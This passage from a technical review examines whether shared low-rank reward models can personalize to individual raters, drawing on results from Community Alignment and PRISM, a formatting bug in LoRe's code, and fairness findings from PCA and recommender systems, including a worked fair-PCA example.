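Eldagla and colleagues fitted their model to both datasets, using common weights w̄ and personal deviations δ_u. The product Vw̄ is the population direction, the single reward function that best describes all raters together. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves only this function, and the resulting change in accuracy shows how much the personal deviations contributed.

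The experiment used 200 raters from the Community Alignment dataset, each with at least 50 pairs in English. The median rater had 225 pairs, split 60/20/20 into training, tuning and test sets. The embeddings came from Skywork, an existing reward model that predicted 64.0% of the test choices correctly before any fitting. Fitting raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points at every rank from 5 to 20. Removing all the individual terms changed accuracy by only −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, so the whole gain came from the population direction.

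Individual terms brought no gain even for raters with more data, whether the 141 with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250. Eldagla and colleagues also froze the basis and the population direction and fitted only a deviation for each of 60 new raters. The population direction alone predicted 66.6% of these raters' choices, compared with 65.4% after fitting deviations to five pairs per rater and 66.1% after fitting them to 50.

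On PRISM, the population direction predicted 63.3% of choices, and Skywork predicted 59.0%. Each of the 1,029 raters in this test had about 15 pairs for training and 15 for testing. On both datasets, a reward function fitted to one rater predicted that rater's choices no better than a function fitted to another rater chosen at random.

### What the controls could detect

Eldagla and colleagues ran the method on two datasets in which they had planted individual preferences, because a method that finds none may be unable to detect them.

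The first was the population of 60 simulated raters used earlier to compare signed and non-negative weights. Each simulated rater likes a few of ten concepts and dislikes a few others, and all of them judge the same pool of responses. A single function for everyone was right 52% of the time, while a rater's own function was right 91% of the time. Averaged over four runs, a rater's own function beat another rater's by 40 percentage points, compared with about zero for real people. Even under favourable conditions, with 240 comparisons per rater and no inconsistent answers or near-ties, about half the fitted functions resembled another rater's true function more than that of the rater they were fitted to.

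For the second control, Eldagla and colleagues used the opposite preferences planted in two groups of PRISM's raters. They first removed any preference the real choices showed along the chosen direction. Accuracy was 0.54 with nothing planted and 0.83 with the planted signal described earlier.

Eldagla and colleagues don't give the sizes of the two groups, but their results suggest that the groups were nearly equal. The results therefore don't show how small a group the method could find. With the strongest signal, individual functions were right about 90% of the time and a single function for everyone 52–53%. If the single function followed the larger group, with a share q of the raters, it would be right for 90% of that group's choices and 10% of the smaller group's, or 0.1 + 0.8q overall. An accuracy of 53% gives q ≈ 0.54. If the smaller group had been only 10% of the raters, the single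 function would have scored about 82%.

The control therefore provides little evidence about small minorities. It also used opposite tastes, which one signed function can represent, rather than a concern that only some raters have. Even the weakest planted signal was unusually strong, so the weakest signal the method can detect on PRISM is unknown.

### The error in LoRe's code

These results conflict with the published results for LoRe. Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe was 71.0% accurate on PRISM, compared with 62.5% for a pooled model and 58.0% for the pretrained reward model. They also found that LoRe was as accurate for new raters as for those in the training data.

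When Eldagla and colleagues ran the code released with LoRe, they got an accuracy of about 98%, which is implausibly high for predicting human choices. The code stored each chosen response as ordinary text but each rejected response as a Python list, so the rejected text reached the reward model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. The test data had the same flaw, so a model could score well by picking the response without brackets. Once both responses had the same format, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the pretrained model's.

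They also found that the same code implemented LoRe's optional penalty incorrectly. The penalty is meant to pull the basis towards the pretrained reward function, but the code had loaded one column of an unrelated internal layer instead of that function.

The published PRISM result is the most clearly in doubt. Eldagla and colleagues say that private correspondence with LoRe's developers confirmed that the formatting error had affected the published accuracies. Its exact effect is hard to reconstruct, because LoRe's published 71% is far below 98%, and a pooled linear model, which could also have exploited the brackets, had a published accuracy of only 62.5%. The data behind the published table probably differed from what the released code produces. Until someone reruns the experiment, the 71% isn't good evidence that shared-basis models can personalize for real people. Later comparisons that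 include LoRe on PRISM, such as the one in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, need the same check on their preprocessing.

Bose and colleagues also reported gains on two other datasets. On the most diverse simulated raters in PersonalLLM, LoRe was right 93.8% of the time and the pooled model 86.4%. On summaries of Reddit posts judged by 40 real workers, with the larger training set, the figures were 66.5% and 63.7%. Eldagla and colleagues didn't rerun either experiment. The PersonalLLM gain is still plausible, because those raters really are mixtures of ten reward functions.

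On Community Alignment, the corrected LoRe scored about 3 points below the pretrained reward model. It predicted 99.5% of its training choices but only 61% of the test choices, so it had mostly memorized the training data. Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe without its optional penalty but tuned the penalties in their own method, which predicted 72.5% of the training choices and 67% of the test choices. The contrast mainly shows the risk of fitting thousands of coefficients to a few hundred raters without a penalty.

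### Why individual terms might add nothing

People may not differ much on these tasks. Summaries of Reddit posts offer a useful comparison because a few workers judged thousands of them, so there is no shortage of data. Dong and colleagues found that each of the five most active workers agreed with the majority vote 81–87% of the time. Almost every method they tried had about the same accuracy, with or without personalization.

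That agreement is inflated because each worker's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people choosing at random would agree with their majority 69% of the time. Dong and colleagues also report that the five workers were unanimous on 51% of items and that at least two dissented on 27%, which means any two workers agreed about 75% of the time. If workers would also repeat only about 75% of their own choices, all the disagreement would come from inconsistency, and there would be no differences in preference to personalize for. No questions were repeated, so this is a guess, but a reasonable one given how inconsistent PRISM's raters were in the tests described earlier.

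A follow-up with PRISM's own raters also found little to gain from individual terms. For *PRISM-X*, 530 of them returned after two years and talked to four language models without knowing which was which. One model was generic, one had a written description of the user, one was fine-tuned on all PRISM raters' choices together, and one was fine-tuned with the version of P-RLHF that mixes each rater's personal vector from shared ones. Raters preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two, but the personal vectors brought only "marginal gains" over pooled training. A strength of this test is that people judged responses written for them. However, it relied on the few choices each person had made two years earlier, and some tastes may have changed since.

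Too little data could explain the result on PRISM, which Dong and colleagues regard as too small for modeling individuals. It is a weaker explanation for Community Alignment, where even raters with 250 pairs gained nothing. But both datasets may be too small to detect values held by small groups. The threshold given earlier for principal component analysis gives a rough estimate of how many raters must hold a value before it can be distinguished from noise, assuming the value decides every choice they make. In Community Alignment, with 200 raters and 135 training pairs per rater, the minimum is 5% of raters. In PRISM, with 15 training pairs per rater, it is 21%, or more than 200 people. These minimums would fall to 1.6% and 6.5% if nearly all the variation in the embeddings lay in 400 dimensions.

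A few raters could also have benefited without it showing in the average, and checking raters individually wouldn't reliably reveal this. The Community Alignment test had about 45 pairs per rater, so each rater's accuracy has a standard error of 7 percentage points.

Another possibility is that the embedding lacks the information that distinguishes the raters. Skywork's developers trained it to produce one general score, so its final layer may keep little information about qualities that don't affect that score. Neither control tests this explanation, because Eldagla and colleagues planted every preference as a direction in the embedding. They acknowledge that they could have missed preferences encoded differently. A simple check would be to repeat the study with embeddings from a model that isn't a reward model.

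In PRISM, the responses may also have been too similar for raters to express their values by choosing between them. Zhang and colleagues tested this with two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. They had a language model relabel every choice in the PRISM conversations as if all raters consistently preferred, for example, the more traditional response. Then they fine-tuned two language models on the new labels and measured how often each became more traditional than the original model.

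| Preference in the relabelled data | PRISM's original responses | Responses written to differ in values |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 53–56% | 81–82% |
| Secular-rational | 52–53% | 64–70% |
| Survival | 60–62% | 81–85% |
| Self-expression | 62–63% | 87–96% |

The figures are for direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on choices without a separate reward model. A figure of 50% means no change. Training on the original responses had little effect, even though the labels treated all 1,500 raters as agreeing. For the last column, Zhang and colleagues kept the same prompts but asked a single model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", so the responses made the difference. In PRISM, a rater with traditional values had few chances to show those values, whatever the rank of the reward model.

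Community Alignment uses this second way of writing responses, and individual terms still added nothing there, so similarity between responses can't be the whole explanation. But Eldagla and colleagues kept only English data, which excludes almost everyone in France, Italy and Brazil, as well as the Indian raters who worked in Hindi. Their 200 raters were probably much more alike than the raters in the full dataset.

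Finally, the population direction may already include some individual preferences. People write most of their own prompts, and an embedding represents the prompt together with the response. If people who ask about prayer tend to like devout answers, a single function can learn to score devout answers higher in those conversations. *PRISM-X* suggests that pooled training can personalize in this way. The effect is limited because people with different values often ask the same thing. Kirk and colleagues found a cluster of PRISM prompts asking whether God exists, written by seven religious and seven irreligious people. People's preferences still differed within such clusters.

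Together, these results make it unlikely that most raters in the two datasets have strong personal preferences that a linear model of this embedding could learn from the available choices. A small group may still have such preferences.

### Which groups have the larger errors

No published study seems to report the residuals or pairwise accuracy of a shared-basis reward model broken down by country, gender, age, ethnicity, education, religion, politics or stated values. Eldagla et al. and Bose et al. report averages over raters. Existing work on groups measures other things, and some of it is less relevant than it sounds.

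*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tests the fairness of eight reward models towards eight academic fields, which it treats as occupational groups. For 2,000 papers from each field, the models scored the real abstract as a response to a prompt requesting one. Every model gave some fields higher average scores than others, and at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields differed significantly. But Bradley–Terry scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt. A model could score every physics abstract a point higher than every economics abstract and still predict all the choices of physicists and economists correctly. No raters took part, so the study can't show whose choices the models get wrong.

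*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) comes closer, since it measures how well the opinions that reward models favour match people's opinions, partly using PRISM. It found significant differences between reward models, which is a reason to care which pretrained model supplies the embedding. It didn't measure how often a shared model mispredicts each group.

Kirk and colleagues compared which language models different groups in PRISM preferred, but not how well a reward model predicts each group's preferences. One model ranked seven places higher among raters in Africa than it did overall, and another ranked seven places lower among raters in Asia. The order of the top ten also varied considerably between random samples of 100 people, so small regional differences may be due to chance.

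In a more informative experiment on who chooses, they repeatedly drew 100 US raters, used the sample's average scores to pick one language model for everyone, and recorded how highly the population rated that model. Compared with the models picked by representative samples, those picked by samples of white raters were liked slightly better by the population as a whole but less by non-white raters. A developer looking only at the overall average would therefore have preferred the all-white panel. US raters chose even the most popular model as their favorite only 45% of the time when it appeared, usually alongside three others.

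Safety ratings show that grouping raters by a single attribute can be too coarse. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analyses the DICES data, in which between 60 and 104 people from the United States and India rated each of 1,340 conversations with chatbots. It uses multilevel models, which estimate an effect for each group while pulling the estimates for small groups towards the average. Race or ethnicity, gender and age affected the ratings in combination, and their effects also depended on how harmful the conversation was. A reward model could therefore be equally accurate for men and women, and for each ethnicity, but still do badly for women of one ethnicity. Checking combinations requires many raters per conversation, which DICES has and PRISM doesn't.

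### Demographic groups and value groups

Even a careful breakdown by demographic group could miss most of the problem, since people who share a value may be spread across all the groups. Suppose a reward model is right 80% of the time for most raters and 50% of the time for those who care mainly about sources. If these raters make up 15% of one country and 5% of another, the model's accuracy is 75.5% in the first country and 78.5% in the second. The gap is 30 points between the value groups but only 3 points between the countries. In general, the gap between two demographic groups is the gap between the value groups multiplied by the difference in the minority's share, so there is no gap if the minority's share is the same in both.

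The best available evidence suggests that people's values do cut across countries in this way. Before collecting Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 other people, in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, on topics such as travel or writing. Each prompt came with responses written to express opposite values, a balanced response, and a language model's usual answer. Preferences varied widely within each country but were distributed similarly across the five. The two value dimensions didn't explain differences between countries, even though researchers had derived them from international surveys. Those surveys ask about God, abortion and national pride, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that everyday requests bring out fewer national differences.

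The same survey shows that even a large value group can be badly served. When 21 language models answered the prompts in English, their positions on the two dimensions covered only 41% of people. The other 59% were closer to the traditional or survival end of at least one dimension than any model was. This probably overstates the mismatch, because the main analysis left out every case in which someone picked the usual answer. Americans picked it 61% of the time and Indians 35%. When Zhang and colleagues put those cases back, people's positions moved towards self-expression, though many in every country still leaned towards survival values.

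*PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a newer dataset of values from several countries, criticizes PRISM for lacking diversity in values and for tilting strongly towards Western countries. The survey results suggest that these are separate faults. Recruiting in more countries would help with values that differ between nations, but much less with values that divide people within each nation, unless the responses also let raters express them.

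Researchers could run the missing breakdown now. Eldagla and colleagues report that one fit to the 200 Community Alignment raters takes about three minutes on an ordinary processor once the embeddings exist, and both datasets include the necessary attributes. With two groups of 200 PRISM raters and 15 test pairs each, the gap in accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.2 points. That is small enough to detect a difference of 3 or 4 points between large groups, but researchers could not conclude much about groups of 20.

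Such a study would have to account for differences in what people judged. PRISM's raters wrote their own prompts, so a group for which the model had low accuracy might have asked about harder subjects or seen responses that were nearly equal in quality. Community Alignment includes 2,582 prompts for which at least ten people gave judgements, so researchers can compare different raters' choices among the same responses.

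Grouping raters by values is harder than grouping them by age or country. PRISM asked people before their conversations how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity. Kirk and colleagues found that these answers correlated only weakly with the qualities people credited when explaining their choices, so someone who says they value creativity may rarely choose on that basis. In Community Alignment, raters gave written reasons for 44% of their choices. A researcher could group raters by the reasons they repeatedly give and test whether the model makes more errors for some groups. If a rater like Carla says she chose a response because it was better sourced, her reason shows a preference that her country and age don't.

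## Uneven errors in principal component analysis and recommender systems

Researchers have already broken down errors by group for principal component analysis and recommender systems, two older methods that rely on the same kind of low-rank approximation as shared low-dimensional reward models.

### Unequal errors between groups

In 2018, Samadi and colleagues ran principal component analysis on two datasets about people and computed the reconstruction error for each group separately. The photographs in Labeled Faces in the Wild are 42 by 42 pixels, so each face is a list of 1,764 numbers. Default Credit records 21 attributes of each borrower. The reconstruction error is the average squared distance between a person's data and its projection onto the shared components. If the data were reward coefficients, this would be the average squared length of the residual.

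Women's faces had a larger error than men's. With 20 components, the gap was as much as 10% of the total error. In the credit data, less educated borrowers had a larger error than more educated ones. Adding components reduced the error for every group. The error in the credit data reached zero at 21 components, which are enough to reproduce its 21 attributes exactly, but the face data were far from that point.

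To test whether the gap arose because the dataset contained more men, Samadi and colleagues drew 20 samples of 1,000 faces in which men and women were equally likely to appear. The average error was still higher for women.

Two groups of equal size can still have unequal errors, because one may vary in more directions than the other. Suppose 40 raters care only about brevity, while another 40 split evenly between warmth, sources, humour and formality, ten each, all with the same strength of preference. With K = 2, the basis contains brevity and one of the other four, so it represents all of the first 40 raters but only ten of the second 40. The earlier extreme case from Samadi and colleagues works the same way, but they don't show that women's faces vary in more directions than men's.

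Some of the second group's error is unavoidable at this rank, since even a basis fitted to that group alone would represent only 20 of its 40 members. Samadi and colleagues therefore also measured each group's excess error, which is its error under the shared components minus the lowest error it could have with the same number of components fitted to that group alone. In the example, the shared basis fails to represent 30 raters in the second group, 20 unavoidably and ten because the basis is shared.

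In the follow-up paper *Multi-Criteria Dimensionality Reduction with Applications to Fairness* (2020), Tantipongpipat, Samadi and colleagues report that the excess error for women's faces was about five to ten times that for men's. This ratio alone doesn't determine how much of the 10% gap comes from sharing. If the men's excess were 1% of their total error, sharing would account for 40–90% of the gap, but if it were 0.1%, sharing would account for less than a tenth. The test with equal sampling measured total error rather than excess error, so differences in group size might also explain part of the excess.

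In *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis*, Xu, Yang and Wood (2026) report excess errors for groups given equal weight. They analysed wrist-sensor recordings from a US health survey. They averaged each person's movement over several days into 288 five-minute intervals, then described these daily profiles with two components. They gave each of the four age groups a quarter of the weight, regardless of its size.

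| Age | People | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 6–17 | 1,739 | 291 |
| 18–39 | 1,537 | 151 |
| 40–64 | 1,787 | 85 |
| 65 and over | 992 | 132 |

These are median errors over 30 random splits of the data, measured on people held out from the fitting. Children and teenagers had the largest excess in 29 of the splits, although they weren't the smallest group. But they also varied more from one another over much of the day. Because the errors are in squared units, a group that varies twice as much would have four times the excess even if it lost the same share of its variation. Pairwise accuracy depends on the share lost, so the gap in accuracy between two groups of raters could be smaller than the gap in their excess errors.

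*Worst-case low-rank approximations* (Fries, Reichstein and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that avoids this complication because its two groups have equal weight and equal total variation. The first group's variances along three directions are 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the second group's are 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The best single component for the pooled data is the first direction, which captures 90% of the first group's variation and none of the second's, for an average of 45%. Adding the best second component raises the second group's share to 60% and leaves the first group's at 90%.

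When two groups vary in different directions, small changes in the data can also determine which group the components describe. Tantipongpipat and colleagues simulated two such groups, drew many samples from the same population, and fitted one component to each. The component nearly always followed one group or the other, depending on which varied slightly more in that sample. The same can happen in the 100-rater example, where one more rater who cares about sources can remove warmth from the basis. A developer who recruited raters again in the same way could therefore neglect different people.

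### How few dimensions limit rankings

A standard recommender, like the collaborative ranking described earlier, represents each user and each item with K numbers. *Popularity Bias Alignment Estimates* (2025) explains that, in the simplest case, fitting these numbers means finding the best low-rank approximation of the table of users and items. Fries and colleagues point out that this method, like pooled principal component analysis, assumes that everyone in the table shares the same underlying structure.

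Ohsaka and Togashi proved a limit on how many rankings such a model can produce. A user prefers the first of two items if the user's list of numbers points less than 90 degrees away from the first item's list minus the second's, and prefers the second item otherwise. Each pair of items therefore divides the space of possible users in two with a flat boundary through the origin. Together, these boundaries cut the space into regions, and everyone in the same region gets the same ranking.

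Four items can be ordered in 24 ways. With K = 2, their six pairs give six lines through the origin, which divide the plane into at most 12 regions, so at least half the orders are impossible. With K = 3, all 24 are possible. For n items, Ohsaka and Togashi show that at most n^(2K) complete rankings and at most n^min(m, 2K) different lists of the top m items are possible.

The argument requires only that the score be linear in the user's numbers, so it also applies to reward models with linear weights. For 40 candidate responses to one prompt, the largest number Barreto and colleagues used, a model with two basis functions can produce at most 1,560 of the roughly 10^48 possible rankings. With eight functions, the limit is about 7 × 10^16, far more than the number of people in the world. With any realistic number of functions, then, the problem is which rankings are missing rather than how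 many. Ohsaka and Togashi acknowledge that their bounds don't settle which ones are missing, since even a small set of rankings may be impossible to represent together.

In best-of-n, only the top response matters, and not every candidate can come first. If we plot the candidates by their brevity and warmth scores, a candidate can come first for some rater only if its point is a corner of the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. If the two scores are independent and normally distributed, about eight of the 40 candidates are corners on average. The other 32 or so can't come first under any weights. If the quality of a response's sources is unrelated to its brevity and warmth, the best-sourced response has about a one in five chance of being a corner. Carla may therefore be unable to get it even if someone sets her weights by hand.

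### Popular items and low rank

Ohsaka and Togashi also explain how a few popular items can raise the ranking of similar ones. Suppose a user prefers two popular films to an obscure one. A film whose numbers are the average of the popular films' numbers gets the average of their scores, so it must also rank above the obscure film. More generally, if all users prefer a set of popular items to a set of obscure ones, every item in a certain cone around the popular set must also rank above the obscure ones. Adding items to either set makes the cone larger.

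They tested the effect of rank using film ratings from MovieLens (20,108 items after filtering), listening records from the Million Song Dataset (41,140 items) and ratings from the review site Epinions (3,423 items). They tried ranks from 64 to 4,096 on the first two datasets and from 8 to 512 on Epinions. Models with the lowest ranks recommended items that were much more popular, especially at the top of the list, and were also less accurate. On MovieLens, accuracy stopped improving at a rank of 1,024, but popularity bias was lowest at 512. On the other two datasets, accuracy kept improving at high ranks.

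Some pairs of models were almost equally accurate but differed greatly in how much of the catalogue they ever recommended. A developer who compared only accuracy might choose the smaller model to save memory, and end up with one that never recommends many of the less popular items.

The difference can grow when a system learns from the responses to its own recommendations. In a simulation, Ohsaka and Togashi first trained a model on half of each user's known likes. The model then recommended 50 new items to each user, and those the user had liked became training data for the next round. Models with higher ranks found more of users' likes and collected data on many more items. On MovieLens, ranks of 128 and 256 did worse than 64 in the first round but better afterwards. A standard evaluation covers only one round, so it would have shown rank 64 as the best of the three.

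These experiments measured which items the models neglected, without dividing users into groups. Users with obscure tastes presumably lose most when a system recommends mainly popular items, but confirming this would require evidence about users.

### Users who agree with no group

Early recommenders predicted a person's rating from the ratings of people with similar tastes. In 1999, Mark Claypool and colleagues, working on recommendations for an online newspaper, described "gray sheep", readers who neither consistently agree nor disagree with any group. Someone who always disagrees with a group is easy to predict, like the raters with opposite tastes discussed earlier. A gray sheep's ratings are hard to predict from other people's because they have almost no correlation with anyone else's. In reward-model terms, a gray sheep is off-subspace or answers inconsistently.

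Later work often combines these cases. In *Leave No User Behind*, Li, Urbano and Hanjalic (2021) count as non-mainstream both people who like rarely chosen items and people who dislike what most others like. They studied ratings and written reviews of Amazon videos (5,130 users), Amazon music (5,541 users) and beer (3,703 users). Their method adds a penalty to a review-based recommender so that the numbers representing each user must retain enough information to reconstruct that user's reviews. They then compared users according to how well the original recommender had predicted their ratings.

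| Users, by original error | Video | Music | Beer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | −0.004 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Next 40% | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| Next 40% | 0.027 | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| Highest 10% | −0.031 | −0.017 | −0.012 |

The figures show the reduction in typical error, in stars on a five-star scale, so a negative number means predictions got worse. The changes in the first row are too small to distinguish from zero. The penalty slightly helped the middle 80% of users and harmed the 10% with the worst predictions, who are the users a method for non-mainstream tastes should help most. Li, Urbano and Hanjalic call this harm "collateral damage" to people who are hard to satisfy anyway.

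The study can't establish that unusual taste causes poor recommendations, because it identifies non-mainstream users by the errors themselves. The video data also had only about seven ratings per user, and the test set held a tenth of them, so a user's error often depended on a single rating. Li, Urbano and Hanjalic cite more direct evidence from earlier research, which found that music listeners with non-mainstream tastes were likely to receive the worst recommendations.

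Reading reviews made far more difference than the penalty. Compared with a recommender that used only ratings, the original review-reading recommender reduced the typical error from 1.16 to 0.97 stars for videos and from 1.04 to 0.67 for beer. The users with the worst predictions gained most, but such users tend to look better under any second model because some of their errors under the first model were due to chance. Li, Urbano and Hanjalic therefore trained the ratings-only model again and found that reading reviews helped these users more than retraining did. They tuned the settings for the review-reading model and reused them for the ratings-only model, which probably exaggerates the overall improvement.

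People with unusual tastes may still supply a lot of data. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) classifies users as niche if the average popularity of the items they have used is below the median. It reports that a statistically significant number of niche users are highly active. This may be partly because anyone who watches enough films will run out of popular ones. If the finding also holds for raters, a developer can't assume that better estimates of individual weights would solve the problem, because an active rater can supply plenty of comparisons and still have preferences outside the shared subspace.

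### How far the comparison with reward models holds

Recommender data are incomplete in a way that comparison data usually aren't. People rarely rate films that don't interest them, and the system influences which films they see. Many recommenders also treat items a user has never used as less preferred than those they have. Bayesian personalized ranking, a common training method, uses the same logistic penalty as the Bradley–Terry model, but its "rejected" item is usually one the user hasn't used.

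*Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (2025) reports that this method arranges items mainly along an axis from obscure to popular. Every user who chooses an item pulls its numbers towards their own, so popular items are pulled many more times. Reward models are unlikely to inherit this bias, because a rater normally sees both responses before choosing, and most responses go to only one or a few raters, so a response can't accumulate thousands of votes. The qualities that most raters reward still have the most influence on the basis, for the reasons given in the sum-of-squares argument.

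A similar feedback loop could arise with language models. If a developer trains a language model with a reward model that gives no weight to sources, the language model may write fewer well-sourced responses. If the developer then collects comparisons between the language model's new responses, raters like Carla will have fewer chances to show what they want. The PRISM relabelling experiment supports part of this argument, since it found that people can't express their values when the available responses hardly differ in those values. But Ohsaka and Togashi's simulation doesn't show how strong the loop would be for language models, or whether a higher rank would weaken it.

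Another difference favours reward models, which receive an embedding of every response, including those that no rater has seen. A recommender that uses only ratings must estimate each item's numbers from the ratings it received, so it has little information about an item with only three. The gains from using reviews suggest that information about content is especially useful for people with unusual tastes. The limit on rankings remains, however, because a reward model still reduces the embedding to K scores before applying the rater's weights. Reward bases also have far fewer dimensions than the recommenders in these experiments, where 64 was a low rank for films and songs.

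Evidence from principal component analysis isolates the effect of rank better than evidence from recommenders, because researchers have the full data and don't have to infer them from choices. It confirms that minimising average error can leave groups with unequal errors even when they have equal weight, and that result applies to any squared-error fit of reward functions. The sizes of the gaps can't be applied to reward models, since a tenfold difference in excess error between women's and men's faces isn't evidence about whether women's preferences are harder to represent than men's.

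Errors in a reward model can also affect more people than errors in a recommender system. A poor recommendation mainly affects the user who receives it, and that user can still search the catalogue for something else. The same is roughly true when a reward model selects responses for one person. But if a developer combines many raters' fitted rewards to train a single language model, an omission in the basis affects everyone who uses that model, including people who never rated anything. Users who want better sources can ask for them, but they can't browse the responses that the model has learned not to write.

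## Remedies that change how the shared basis is fitted

A developer who wants to keep one shared model can change its rank, the loss it is fitted to minimise, or the weight given to each rater. Some of these changes require knowing which raters are in the minority, but others could help minority raters whom nobody has identified.

### Raising the rank

In the 100-rater example, a third basis function brings every residual to zero, and the developer doesn't need group labels to add it.

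However, the developer can choose how many functions to add but not what they represent. Each new function represents the disagreement with the next-largest tally. The ten raters who care about sources have a tally of 10, and ninety raters can match that by disagreeing about another quality with a strength of one-third. Suppose the ninety also split over humour and, independently, over formality, with coefficients of plus and minus 0.35. Both tallies are about 11, so the third and fourth functions represent humour and formality, and no function represents the ten raters' preference about sources until K = 5.

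Extra functions can also fit noise. If too few raters share a value for it to pass the detection threshold described earlier, estimation error scatters it over many directions. With 1,000 raters there are about 1,000 such directions, so each added function recovers very little of the value.

A larger basis also makes every rater's weights harder to estimate. For consistent raters with no residual and 15 comparisons each, the simple averaging method used for the threshold gives an expected accuracy of about 76% with eight functions but only 66% with 32. A penalty on the weights reduces this loss of accuracy, but it also pulls unusual raters' weights towards the average.

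On real data, the gains from a higher rank have been small. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, found a slight improvement from using two basis functions instead of one and no noticeable improvement from adding more. Eldagla and colleagues had found much the same. These results are averages, so they could hide gains for a few people.

### Comparing each group with its own best basis

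If the rank has to stay fixed, the developer can change what the fit minimises. Fair principal component analysis, which Samadi and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses the excess error described in the previous section. Let Σ_g be the average of r_u r_uᵀ over the raters in group g, and let P be the projection onto the shared functions. The group's loss is

loss_g(P) = c_g − tr(PΣ_g),

where c_g is the sum of the K largest eigenvalues of Σ_g. This is the average squared length that the group's own best basis would keep, and tr(PΣ_g) is what the shared basis keeps. Fair PCA chooses the P that makes the largest loss of any group as small as possible.

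Some methods use each group's raw error without comparing it with the error under the group's own best basis. Pelegrina and Duarte (2022), in *A novel approach for Fair Principal Component Analysis based on eigendecomposition*, try to equalise the groups' raw errors. This is simpler because it only requires searching over a single weighting factor. But Samadi and colleagues warn that a target based on raw errors can make one group worse off with little or no benefit to the other.

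In the earlier example with two groups of 40, the first group cares only about brevity, and the second splits evenly among four other qualities. With K = 2, ordinary PCA gives the first group an average squared residual of 0 and the second 0.75. Minimising the larger residual brings both to 0.6, which raises the first group's by 0.6 to lower the second's by only 0.15. Fair PCA compares each group's residual with the lowest it could get from a basis of its own, which is 0 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. It gives residuals of 0.2 and 0.7, so each group is 0.2 above its minimum.

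### The 100-rater example at rank 2

For the ninety majority raters, the average squared coefficients are 1 for brevity, 0.25 for warmth and 0 for sources. For the ten minority raters, they are 0, 0 and 1. Two functions can fit either group perfectly on its own, so each group's loss is its average squared residual.

The best basis keeps brevity, since dropping it would cost the majority most. The other function can be a mixture,

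cos φ × warmth + sin φ × sources.

At φ = 0 it is pure warmth, and at φ = 90° it is pure sources. A majority rater's warmth coefficient has a squared size of 0.25, and the mixture misses a share sin²φ of it. The minority's coefficient for sources has a squared size of 1, and the mixture misses a share cos²φ. As φ increases, the majority's loss rises and the minority's falls, so the larger of the two is smallest where they meet:

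0.25 sin²φ = cos²φ, which gives tan²φ = 4 and sin²φ = 0.8.

The second function is therefore 0.447 × warmth + 0.894 × sources, and both groups have a loss of 0.2. This is 16% of the majority's squared length of 1.25 and 20% of the minority's squared length of 1. These shares can be converted into accuracies with the angle formula.

| Basis | Majority residual | Minority residual | Total over 100 raters | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy |
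|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity and warmth (ordinary PCA) | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100% | 50% |
| Brevity and the mixture (fair PCA) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20 | 87% | 85% |
| Brevity and sources | 0.25 | 0 | 22.5 | 85% | 100% |
| All three functions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Fair PCA doubles the total residual and lowers average accuracy from 95% to about 87%. Ninety raters each lose 13 percentage points of accuracy, while ten each gain 35. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is for the model to be wrong about a rater half the time than one time in eight, a judgment that can't be made mathematically.

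Even a developer who accepts that trade might prefer the third row. Replacing warmth with sources gives the same average accuracy as fair PCA, and the worse-off group still has 85%. The minority gains 15 points, while the majority loses less than two more. Fair PCA does not select this basis because it compares squared lengths, and 0.25 is more than 0.2.

The mixture also gives people preferences they don't have. The raters who like warmth have the true vector (1, 0.5, 0), but their projection is (1, 0.1, 0.2), so the model gives sources twice as much weight as warmth. For those who dislike warmth, the projection is (1, −0.1, −0.2). A language model trained on that reward would learn to avoid good sources for 45 people who have no opinion about them.

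### Extra dimensions and more groups

Finding the fair basis is harder than ordinary PCA because a projection must include each direction fully or leave it out, and these all-or-nothing choices don't form a convex set. Samadi and colleagues relax this constraint by giving each direction a weight from 0 to 1, with the weights adding up to K. The relaxed problem is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem solvable in polynomial time. They show that, for two groups, some solution has at most two fractional weights. That solution therefore uses at most K + 1 directions, and its largest loss is no greater than that of the best K-dimensional basis.

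The theorem guarantees that a fast method can match the best K-dimensional answer by using one extra dimension. It does not show that treating two groups equally well requires the extra dimension, and a developer who can use K + 1 functions may be able to do much better than the best K-dimensional answer. In the 100-rater example, one relaxed solution includes brevity fully, sources with a weight of 0.8 and warmth with a weight of 0.2. Its losses are 0.2, but the same three directions at full weight would bring both losses to zero.

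Two groups don't need the extra dimension at all, as Tantipongpipat and colleagues later proved. For k groups, Samadi and colleagues' method needs up to k − 1 extra dimensions, and the follow-up reduced this to

⌊√(2k + 1/4) − 3/2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. That is one extra dimension for three groups, three for ten groups and 12 for 100. Equal losses are no longer guaranteed with more than two groups, only that none exceeds the best achievable maximum.

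In principle, a developer without group labels could treat every rater as a separate group. A single rater's reward function is one direction, so each rater's loss would be their whole squared residual. With 1,000 raters, the formula allows up to 43 extra dimensions, several times the size of a typical reward basis. Tantipongpipat and colleagues also prove that finding the exact answer is NP-hard when the number of groups can grow, even for a single direction. The basis would also depend mainly on the rater who is hardest to fit, who may well be answering at random.

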